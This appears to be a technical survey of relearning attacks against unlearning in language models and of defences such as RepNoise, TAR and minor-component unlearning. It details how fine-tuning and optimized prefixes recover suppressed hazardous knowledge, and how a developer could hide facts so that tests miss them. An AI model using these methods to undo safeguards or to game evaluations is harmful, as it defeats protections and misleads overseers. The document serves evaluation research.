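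where p is the probability of the right answer among the eight possible answers of that kind. The gain after u updates is L(u) − L(0), and Zhou averaged it over u = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The savings S are the difference between two histories' average gains. Zhou repeated the experiment with three random seeds, first with two histories and then with all three:

| Comparison | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
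|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARNED − CONTROL (two histories) | 0.160 | 0.209 | 0.162 | 0.177 |
| LEARNED − CONTROL (three histories) | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| WRONG − CONTROL | 0.022 | 0.009 | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| LEARNED − WRONG | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.171 |

The units are nats (natural-log units). The main result, 0.177, means that early relearning raised the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large for facts the model had once learned. All three confidence intervals for this comparison were above zero, but in the repeat with three histories, one was not.

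The WRONG history had no positive effect on average. In the two-weight model, a history of learning the opposite answer would have produced full savings, because only a general readiness survived. Zhou's result suggests that something more specific survived in the language model. Practice at the question may also have helped, but the WRONG model had to overcome its competing answer, which may have cancelled out the benefit. The difference between LEARNED and WRONG therefore probably overstates the specific effect.

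To express the savings in training steps, Zhou also taught the model 192 facts it had never seen in any form. The model typically needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates to give the right answer a probability of 90%. Facts with the LEARNED history reached that level about 0.69 updates sooner than those with the CONTROL history, a saving of about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. Zhou had to estimate this saving by interpolating between measurements taken after two and four updates. For one of the three seeds, the confidence interval for the saving included zero.

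The 18% also includes a head start. Forgetting was only partial, so before relearning, the LEARNED model's log-odds were still 0.38 to 0.43 above the CONTROL model's, more than twice the measured savings of 0.177. Subtracting L(0) removes the head start from the gain, but a model that starts higher might also learn at a different speed. Zhou adjusted for this by comparing facts with similar starting levels, and the advantage stayed positive for every seed, at 0.22 to 0.26. There may have been too few closely matched facts to rely on these numbers. The count of updates has no such adjustment, and a fact that starts closer to 90% has less far to go.

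A measure based on gains can give the wrong sign when a model remembers well. Before the stream of other facts began, S was −4.89 because the LEARNED model already knew the answers and had almost nothing to gain, while the CONTROL model had yet to learn them. From step 50 to step 250, S stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 even though the model's answers first got worse and then partly recovered, so answer quality did not predict the size of the savings over this range.

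Zhou had planned to wait until the LEARNED and CONTROL models gave equivalent answers, which would have removed the head start. The criterion included a Jensen–Shannon distance of at most 0.03 between their answer distributions, but no usable training recipe got below 0.042. Models with the same history and different random seeds were also at least 0.040 apart on average, so the limit was too strict even for them. An equivalence test for unlearning also needs a limit that allows for the normal variation between never-exposed models.

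Training on wrong answers with a larger step size reduced the gap in log-odds to about 0.09, but it did so by breaking the model, whose perplexity on the stream rose to about 1,900. The smaller gap didn't solve the problem, because two models can also match when neither can answer anything.

All these results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on invented facts with three seeds. The forgetting came from ordinary further training, so an unlearning method could leave larger or smaller savings. The difference between LEARNED and CONTROL had also almost disappeared by the sixteenth update, because the two relearning statements contained the answer and the model soon learned it under every history.

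## Relearning on some facts and testing on others

A savings test trains a model on the same answers it is supposed to have lost, so a tester can detect leftover memory only until the model has relearned them. A tester can avoid reteaching the answers being tested by training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the birth years of 785 botanists. The tester randomly picks 628 of these years as training facts, T, and keeps the other 157, including Oda Brennick's, as withheld facts, V. After fine-tuning on T, the model correctly gives Brennick's birth year as 1931. Nobody could work out her birth year from other people's, so unless the model guessed, its weights must still have held it.

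Training on T can expose V because the developer unlearned both together. If unlearning only taught the model to avoid stating birth years, training it to state some of them can undo that for the rest. Deeb and Roger proposed this design in 2024 and call the attack *retraining on T* (RTT). The facts must be close to independent, so that someone who knew T and the rest of the training data still couldn't guess V.

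### Deeb and Roger's experiment

They ran the attack mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Years** asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- **MMLU** covers general knowledge. T and V come from different subject areas.
- **WMDP-Deduped** keeps 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. The full set has near-copies, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and a copy in T would give away its twin in V.
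- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

Each run used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and *random incorrect answer* (RIA), which trains the model on every wrong option. Deeb and Roger unlearned plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing. They kept only unlearned models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5%.

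On the three sets of facts from pretraining, relearning recovered at least 88% of the base model's accuracy with every method. Removal failed even when the model's other abilities were not preserved. When RMU was applied to Years so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, accuracy on the withheld facts was still high after relearning.

For the birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and RIA. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented facts for it to unlearn, may make unlearning methods look better than they are.

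In an earlier version of the experiment, Deeb and Roger had reported successful recovery on the birthdays too, but that dataset accidentally included a few names twice, with different birth years. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced the duplicates, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and RIA disappeared.

### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

The percentages above are *recovery rates*:

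recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT / accuracy on V of the base model after RTT

The base model also trains on T, because practice with the question format can raise its score. But the ratio counts correct guesses as recovery. If the base model scores 70% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that has lost all the tested information still scores about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%.

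Suppose instead that a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then A = s + (1 − s)c, so s = (A − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the unlearned model's share by the base model's gives

corrected recovery = (A_unlearned − c) / (A_base − c)

This corrected rate is zero for a model that only guesses and 100% for one that matches the base model. If the base model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% becomes 81% after the correction, so the result for pretrained facts still holds.

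The correction matters much more for the birthdays. The best value for c is the score of a never-exposed model after the same training, because training on T may improve a model's guesses. Deeb and Roger measured this by training the original Llama model on T without first teaching it the birthdays, and the highest accuracy they got was 31.2%. A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, since the base model can't score more than 100%. The corrected recovery was therefore under 6%. A model that had never learned the birthdays would have done nearly as well, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the uncorrected figure that up to about a third of the knowledge survived.

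The gain in accuracy from relearning is also a misleading measure. A model that goes from 25% to 60% has a much larger gain than one that goes from 50% to 60%, but the attack recovered the same amount from both. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods by their accuracy on the withheld facts after relearning, at points where their accuracy before relearning is almost equal.

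### From accuracy to bits

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal concerns information, and accuracy can be converted into a minimum amount of it. Suppose a question has k equally likely answers, and a tester with access to the weights gets it right with probability p. The tester starts with log₂ k bits of uncertainty. Someone who sees the tester's guess still needs to know whether it is right, which takes at most

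h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, they also need to know which of the other k − 1 answers is correct. The weights must supply the difference, so the information per fact is at least

log₂ k − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(k − 1)

This is *Fano's inequality* from information theory. With two options and 75% accuracy, it gives the 0.19 bits from the coin-toss experiment. With four options and a base model that scores 70%, the three measures compare as follows:

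| Accuracy on V after relearning | Recovery rate | Corrected recovery | Bits per fact, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| 35% | 50% | 22% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 71% | 56% | 0.21 |
| 61.6% | 88% | 81% | 0.43 |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 0.64 |

The lower bound on bits falls faster than accuracy. A model that scores 61.6% has 88% of the base model's accuracy, but its lower bound is only about two-thirds as high. The bound also assumes that all options are equally likely. If a model that was never exposed to the facts can score 40% by ruling out implausible options, the formula gives 0.08 bits per fact that its weights may not contain.

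Because the bound is a minimum, a low value doesn't mean that the weights hold little information. Deeb and Roger built a model for which this can be checked. They froze the second half of its layers and taught it the random birthdays until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second half. This left the first half, where the model had learned the birthdays, unchanged, so the information was certainly still there. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays it was supposed to keep was 82%.

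Retraining on T then brought accuracy back to 83%. Applied to the unlearned model's answers, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.04 bits per fact before relearning and 1.07 bits afterwards. The first half of the layers held at least 1.83 bits per fact, the lower bound for 98% accuracy. Relearning therefore revealed far more of the remaining information than the model's earlier answers had, but not all of it.

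Deeb and Roger tried six step sizes, checked each run after each of six epochs, and reported the best accuracy on V, so they used the withheld answers to choose the result. But by the same arithmetic, choosing among 36 models can add at most log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. An accuracy of 61.6% on 157 facts represents about 68 bits, so the choice can't explain a high recovery. It matters more near the level of guessing, where the best of six independent scores on 157 questions averages about 29% instead of 25%. This could account for much of the control's 31.2% accuracy.

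### When relearning recovers little

A model can also keep information that this attack fails to recover. Deeb and Roger point out that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, undoing the change for T might not restore access to V.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports low recovery with its own unlearning method, JensUn. After relearning on two of five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600, and 9 after 1,000. These counts are small, but a tester who stopped at 200 steps might have reported almost no recovery. The final score of 15% could mean either that the method had removed most of the facts or that training on some topics did little to recover facts about others.

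The design also doesn't suit every target. A tester can divide birth years into independent halves, but can't easily do this with a capability such as programming, because training a model on some programming tasks also teaches it to do others.

### Relearning from related text

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on loosely related text would be enough to recover them. They call this *benign relearning* because the text is harmless and doesn't contain the answers.

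In one experiment, researchers taught the small language model Phi-1.5 about TOFU's invented authors, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of them. For each of the ten, they chose one book and removed every mention of it from the relearning data. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave the second title as "Tensor Law", but after training on questions that mentioned only the first book, it gave the correct title. Relearning recovered over 70% of the missing titles when unlearning had been light, and fewer when it had been more thorough. After about 40 relearning steps, further training reduced the success rate, so more relearning doesn't always make a stronger test.

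Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations between words. Gradient ascent and similar methods make each word of the forget text less likely given the words before it, but they may leave the link between two words in place. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. When they trained it again on text that stopped at "Anthony", the probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose, although "Mark" was not in the relearning text. After 17 relearning steps, the model produced the pair in every test if each original list had contained it seven times, but never if each had contained it only once.

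They also tried several relearning texts on a model that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge by gradient ascent:

| Relearning text | Accuracy on WMDP questions |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant general knowledge, in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant general knowledge, in English | 47.8% |

Training on gibberish had almost no effect, so not just any further training would work. To check that their relearning texts didn't teach the answers, Hu and colleagues used the same texts to train models that had never seen the forget set. On TOFU and the name lists, these models produced none of the missing words. On passages from a Harry Potter novel, training such a model on general facts about the characters didn't improve its ability to continue the text.

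They did not run this control for WMDP, where it would have been most useful because knowing general biology can help a model rule out wrong options. In a separate test with written answers, another language model rated the unlearned model's answers at 1.27 out of 10 before relearning and 6.2 afterwards. The base model scored 5.92. The relearned model may have scored slightly higher because it learned something from the new text, but the difference could also be noise in the ratings.

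### Shared wording and shared topics

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades relearning texts by relevance, found evidence that text on the same topic as the forgotten facts works best at bringing them back, although text of little relevance also brought some back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure matters more than topic. They point out that *BLUR*'s sets of relearning text differed in size, so after one pass a model had trained for more steps on some sets than on others. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took each set's best score, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared.

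They then separated topic from wording on TOFU. The targets were the full names of ten authors whom a Llama-2-7B model had unlearned. The questions typically gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the name. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences by

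similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

Questions about the same authors had an average similarity of 0.23 to the target questions, and questions about different authors had an average of 0.45. In one comparison, training on the same authors recovered none of the names even after 47 steps, while training on different authors recovered 80% after 23 steps. A never-exposed model recovered none of the names with either set at any point tested, so neither set taught the names.

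The unlearned model had mainly lost the standard opening of the answer. When the researchers supplied it ("The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City … is"), the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Relearning other authors' names presumably restored the opening, which let the model produce the missing name. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, where a model failed at old questions because it no longer tended to answer them.

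It also suggests a better way to unlearn. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues rewrote the forget questions in many forms, the answers no longer depended on one opening, and unlearning made the names themselves less likely. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the same relearning attack recovered nothing, though another attack might.

The evidence that wording matters is strong for TOFU, whose questions and answers follow rigid patterns. Another test used ten questions about Harry Potter. Retraining the model on passages that directly or partly answered five of them had little effect, but retraining it on similarly worded questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored its answers to about their original quality.

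The evidence is weaker for WMDP. Yoon, Hong and colleagues took a forgotten passage about an enzyme called ACE and replaced the key terms with nonsense. Training on the altered passage restored most of the lost answers, but it still contained the name ACE, so it shared more than sentence structure with the original. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, German text recovered nearly as much as English text, which is hard to explain by similar wording. Topic and wording probably both matter, to degrees that depend on what the developer unlearned and in what form. A tester who tries only one kind of relearning text could miss much of the information that another kind would recover.

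### When the training facts help with the test facts

Feng and colleagues argue that many reports of failed unlearning are inconclusive because the tests may have introduced the information they detected. Their first example concerns whether the training and test questions are independent. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had never seen any of the authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly on questions about authors the training questions didn't cover.

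TOFU's questions must therefore share patterns that help a model choose among the options. GPT-4 wrote all the author biographies, and its choices may be predictable, for example in how it matches names, birthplaces and genres. A random split into T and V doesn't remove these patterns. If an unlearned model improves on withheld TOFU questions after relearning, some of the improvement may come from the patterns rather than from memory.

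This result is consistent with the 0% controls in the experiments on benign relearning. A pattern that helps a model choose the most plausible of four names will rarely let it produce a particular full name without options to choose from. Withheld facts therefore make a better test when the model must produce long, arbitrary answers than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

### Letters and written answers

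Their second objection is that results depend on format. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions and another that had unlearned biology papers, and trained each on retain data in both formats. The models generally needed fewer examples to relearn when the format matched the one used for unlearning, so an attacker who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the data may underestimate how much information remains. But the formats don't always have to match. After unlearning with sentences, Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy by relearning with multiple-choice questions.

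The scoring method can matter even more. A tester can compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, or look at the text of its answer. Feng and colleagues tried both on a model that had unlearned WMDP, placing an optimized string of tokens, called a *prefix*, before every question. The model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% by text. Fine-tuning attacks tended to restore the base model's accuracy by letter but not by text, particularly after NPO.

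Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with RMU. Relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the base model's 52%, but raised the rating of written answers only from 1.9 to 2.2 out of 10. Many of those answers repeated one token. The researchers then repeated the relearning after zeroing the weights of the layer that RMU had altered. This time the rating rose to 4.8, while multiple-choice accuracy was only 40%. RMU had evidently damaged the model's ability to write about the topic without removing everything the model needed to do so.

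Feng and colleagues are right that testers should report results from several formats, because a user who wants written instructions gains little from a model that can only pick the right letter. The disagreement matters less for whether the weights hold the information. Failure in one format doesn't settle that question, but if a model chooses the right letters far more often than a never-exposed model would after the same attack, the information is in its weights, even if the model can't write the answers out.

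### How much an optimized prompt could carry

The prefix raises a further problem, because it could contain the answers. Feng and colleagues consider an attack from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), in which a prefix of 100 tokens raised accuracy to nearly 55% on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions. Each four-option answer takes two bits, so they estimate that getting 55% of them right requires

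1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token prefix can encode 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. The prefix could therefore encode all the answers it elicited.

Their estimate counts two bits for every right answer, including those a model would get by guessing. By Fano's formula, 55% accuracy requires only 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total. The prefix can hold almost four times that much, which strengthens the objection.

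The prefix's capacity is only an upper limit, however. The prefix also can't contain more information about the answers than was available to the process that produced it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* fitted the prefix on six questions that the base model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. The answers to those six questions amount to 12 bits and provide little information about the answers to the other 1,300.

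Anything else must have come from the unlearned model or the base model. The test is meant to detect information that the search extracted from the unlearned model. Information from the base model would be injection, and the search did use the base model, since it favoured prefixes that kept the unlearned model's internal activations close to the base model's. But it compared them only on the six questions used for fitting, and it is hard to see how those activations could supply hundreds of bits about unrelated questions. The prefix more likely turns off RMU's effect. RMU disrupts a model's activations when it detects a hazardous topic, and the attack was designed to prevent that detection. Turning off one general response takes far fewer bits than listing the answers.

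To support their objection, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions, optimized a prefix on that model using seven of them, and then used the prefix with the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so a prefix can raise a score without reversing any unlearning.

This doesn't show that the prefix carried answers. By Fano's formula, the gain corresponds to about 250 bits, while the seven answers contain 14 bits. The prefix might have picked up the remaining information from the overfitted model, or it might have helped the original model use knowledge it already had. A second prefix, optimized on a model overfitted on randomly chosen answers, would help separate these explanations. If it raised the original model's accuracy just as much, the gain could not have come from the correct answers.

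Another result from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* is harder to attribute to injection. Feng and colleagues report that an RMU model scored 29.9% on the biology questions, and that training it on five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the base model. The gain corresponds to at least 570 bits. Five examples of text can contain that many bits, but they could hardly contain that many about the answers to 1,300 questions they weren't chosen to cover.

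### Subtracting what a never-exposed model learns

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may introduce. Counting bits gives only a rough limit, because nobody knows how much of a training text a model can turn into answers. A more direct reply to their objection is to run the same attack on a never-exposed model and subtract:

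net recovery = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after relearning − accuracy on V of the never-exposed model after the same relearning

Suppose a never-exposed model trains on the 628 botanists in T, learns that most of them were born in the 1920s and 1930s, and then gives the right year for 6% of the withheld botanists. If the unlearned model gets 58% right after the same training, the net recovery is 52 percentage points. Patterns in the data, practice with the format and lucky guesses raise both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of their effect.

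*UNO* (2025) applies this comparison to image generators. Its relearning attack trains each model for 50 steps on 20 examples, then measures how many of the generated images belong to the forgotten class. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than a retrained one, but results differed sharply between datasets. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 images. *UNO* gives no such results for ImageNet because training the comparison model from scratch would have taken too much computation.

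Subtraction can't fix a test in which T reveals too much about V. If training on T allows even a never-exposed model to answer 95% of V, memory can add at most five percentage points. Subtraction also assumes that both models learn equally well from T. If unlearning has damaged a model's general abilities, the model could be worse at using patterns in the data, which would make the net recovery too low.

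Producing a model that was never exposed to the facts also takes little compute only when the facts are invented, such as TOFU's or the random birthdays. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that invented facts may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

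## Models that resist relearning but still hold the information

When relearning doesn't bring back a forgotten fact, the weights may no longer hold it, or the training may have failed to reach it. A toy model shows how training can miss a fact that is still there. Suppose the model has learned whether each of many botanists was born before 1930 (−1) or later (+1), and its output for botanist i is

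output_i = a · b_i

The weight b_i stores the answer, and a is a switch that all the botanists share. In the base model, a is 1. Setting a to 0 makes every output 0 but leaves every b_i unchanged. Fine-tuning on some of the botanists then raises a back to about 1, which restores the right answer for every botanist, including Oda Brennick, even though the training data didn't mention her.

The developer could slow this recovery by making training harder in general. Suppose the developer changes the output to 0.01 · a · b_i, adds the same factor of 0.01 for every other subject, and sets the switch to 100 for each subject the model should still know. At the same step size, each step now changes a by a hundredth as much, and each change in a has a hundredth of the effect on the output, so recovery takes 10,000 times as many steps. New subjects are just as slow to learn, much as in networks that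 have lost plasticity. An attacker can cancel the slowdown by making the step size 10,000 times as large.

If the developer adds the factor only for botanists, training is harder only near the forget set. The model still learns chemistry at the usual speed, so a test on other subjects would not detect this.

The developer could also give each botanist a separate switch and hide the facts by setting every switch to 0. Fine-tuning on 628 botanists would then turn on their 628 switches and leave Brennick's off, however long it continued. In all these cases every b_i is unchanged, so the developer has not removed any of the information.

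### Noise in the activations

RepNoise, the method introduced in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), makes training harder near the forget set. It is meant for open models, whose users can fine-tune them on harmful material. Its loss has the form

L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. L_noise is small when the activations on harmful text look like Gaussian noise. The last term is gradient ascent on harmful text, applied at every layer rather than only at the output. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that freezing the lower layers removed nearly all the protection, while freezing the upper ones had almost no effect.

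Rosati and colleagues describe the method as removing the mutual information between the model's activations and harmful text. This is a weaker condition than Deeb and Roger's, which concerns the weights. In the toy model, once a is 0, a · b_i is 0 for every botanist. This activation then carries no information about the answers, but the weight b_i still does.

How well RepNoise works also depends heavily on its settings and the random seed. Rosati and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat it with a larger step size and 10,000 harmful examples.

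Deeb and Roger ran their relearning attack on a model that the RepNoise researchers supplied, trying more step sizes and training lengths than they used for other methods. The best accuracy they reached matched that of the original model after the same kind of fine-tuning. RepNoise therefore made the information harder to reach without removing a measurable amount of it, at least in this model.

### Training against simulated attacks

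TAR (tampering attack resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), builds the attack into the defence. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, measures how much the copy recovers, and changes the original weights so that a copy attacked in this way would recover less. The developer minimizes

average over attacks of L_recovery(attack(θ)) + λ L_retain(θ)

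where attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and L_recovery is high if the attacked model has regained the hazardous knowledge. This loss favours any weights from which the simulated attacks make poor progress, whether or not those weights still hold the knowledge.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity versions, usually with 500 steps. The attacks differed in optimizer, step size, batch size and data. Most of them defeated earlier safeguards, but TAR withstood a wide range of them. TAR was less reliable against some step sizes outside the range used in the simulations, and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. The best-known such method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added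 to them.

*TamperBench* (2026) compared several defences after tuning both the attacks and the defences for strength. Tuning the defences helped against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful training data. A variant of TAR lowered one Llama model's score for harmful answers from 0.39 to 0.22. Another defence, Booster, lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. None of the defences withstood full-strength LoRA fine-tuning.

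### Flatter losses and minor components

A short relearning attack doesn't move the weights very far. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) tries to make unlearning hold throughout the region such an attack can reach. The developer minimizes

maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

where L is the unlearning loss and δ is a small change to the weights. The result is a flatter loss surface, on which the forget set stays suppressed within a distance ρ of the final weights. An attacker who moves the weights farther than ρ may still recover everything.

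*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for changes that relearning is slow to reverse. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations on the forget set vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and the rest are minor. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. A simplified, linear analysis gives the share of the change that relearning reverses in one component after T steps as about

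1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. If relearning reverses 90% of the change in a component with variance 1 after ten steps, it reverses only 2.3% in a component with variance 0.01. Reaching 90% there would take 1,000 steps.

*Minor component unlearning* (MCU) therefore subtracts the average activation's direction and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the changes fall mostly on the remaining components. The paper tests MCU on top of two other methods. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of MLP layers to be perpendicular to their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates. The table gives the percentage accuracy on withheld facts after relearning, and its last row gives the original model's accuracy. Guessing would give about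 25%.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| With CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU then improves all three results, whereas SAM does better than MCU on cybersecurity but makes the biology result slightly worse. Among models with nearly equal accuracy before relearning, MCU still lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. The tests are small, with about 41 and 29 withheld questions (a fifth of the full sets of 203 and 144), so differences of a few points could be partly chance.

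The researchers also tried an attack aimed at MCU, training the model to reproduce the original model's activations on the relearning facts. Accuracy on the withheld facts reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. The attack requires a copy of the original model, so nobody would need it in practice, but it is a harder test than ordinary relearning.

Scores this close to guessing could mean that MCU overwrote the details that distinguish one fact from another, which the paper argues are held in minor components. Or the facts may have survived somewhere that relearning is slow to reach, as the formula predicts. The published comparisons don't settle which explanation is right, because they include neither a model never exposed to the facts nor a test of how well the unlearned model learns something new.

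### Facts hidden separately

Deeb and Roger used a model whose frozen layers still held the forgotten birthdays to test whether relearning some facts would reveal others that a model had hidden individually. The retain set consisted of random birthdays for other random names. Withholding all birthdays would have reduced the model's accuracy on that set, so it had to tell individual people apart.

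Relearning still raised the model's accuracy from 35% to 83%, so the model evidently did not have a separate switch for each person. Deeb and Roger caution that this may not hold for facts that a model hides in more natural circumstances.

Layered unlearning is designed to limit how much of the forget set returns when a model relearns part of it. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes dividing the forget set into parts, here called A, B and C, and unlearning them in stages. The developer first trains the model to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. Relearning C should undo only the last stage and leave A and B blocked, but relearning A should undo every stage.

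The table gives results for general-knowledge questions from MMLU, with RMU as the unlearning method and multiple-choice questions as the relearning data:

| Relearned part | Tested part | Accuracy with RMU | Accuracy with layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 49% | 40% |
| A | C | 51% | 56% |
| B | A | 52% | 30% |
| B | C | 51% | 59% |
| C | A | 53% | 33% |
| C | B | 52% | 39% |

Layering protected A well and B somewhat, but C was slightly easier to recover than with ordinary RMU. The order of unlearning therefore determines which facts an attacker can use to recover the others.

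The low scores for A also depended on the form of the relearning data. The layered model scored 30% on A after relearning B from questions, but 54% after relearning B from ordinary text. Text about B should teach little about A, so much of A was probably still in the weights. A tester who used only questions could have concluded that the method had removed nearly all of A.

### Two controls

To distinguish resistance from removal, a tester can measure how fast the unlearned model learns something new. One set of new facts should be unrelated to the forget set, such as the melting points of invented metals. Another should closely resemble it, such as the birth years of newly invented botanists, with the same kinds of names and wording. A never-exposed model then needs to learn the same material, including the forget set. The table gives invented numbers of training steps for five models, each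 with its best step size:

| Model | New metals | New botanists | Forgotten botanists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Unlearned, information removed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Unlearned, answers suppressed | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Suppressed, and harder to train in general | 1,500 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Suppressed, and harder to train on botanists | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |

Both resistant models learn the forgotten botanists five times as fast as new ones, a saving of 80%, which indicates that they still hold the information. A tester who looked only at the last column would miss this, because both models need as many steps as a never-exposed model. Training on new metals identifies the model that is harder to train in general, but not the one that resists training only on botanists, so a tester needs both new metals and new botanists.

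An unlearned model could also need 900 steps to relearn the facts about the forgotten botanists, when a never-exposed model needs only 300. The 600 extra steps show that the unlearned model is harder to train on these facts, but not whether it still holds them. A developer might present the extra steps as evidence of unusually thorough unlearning, but no model can hold less information about the botanists than the never-exposed model, which has none, because mutual information can't fall below zero.

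A developer might also have made only the forgotten facts hard to train, for example by training the model firmly on wrong years, while new botanists stayed as easy to learn as usual. The tester can train one copy of the model on Brennick's true birth year and another on a false one, and see which learns faster. If the copy trained on the true year consistently learns faster across many people, the weights probably still favour the true years. The test could still miss a fact hidden behind its own switch, because training in the toy model can turn a switch to −1 as easily as to 1.

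### A never-exposed model from filtered data

These comparisons need a never-exposed model, which for facts from pretraining means training a second model on filtered data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, training one on 550 billion unfiltered tokens and others on the same number of tokens from data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

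The researchers made a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data. A small classifier could examine the rest, but the strictest version removed them all. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

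WMDP's biology questions are a poor measure of ignorance, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that shows the model one answer at a time and compares the probabilities it gives them. On this version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

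For comparison, they protected the unfiltered model with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model's activations on harmful text to be perpendicular to their original values. They then fine-tuned all the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its ability to answer questions about biological threats, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the filtered models hadn't learned the answers from the articles, the circuit-broken model must have had the answers all along.

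In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance, but its cause is different from that of RepNoise's or TAR's resistance. The filtered models are slow to acquire the knowledge because they are learning it for the first time, not because anything in them makes training harder.

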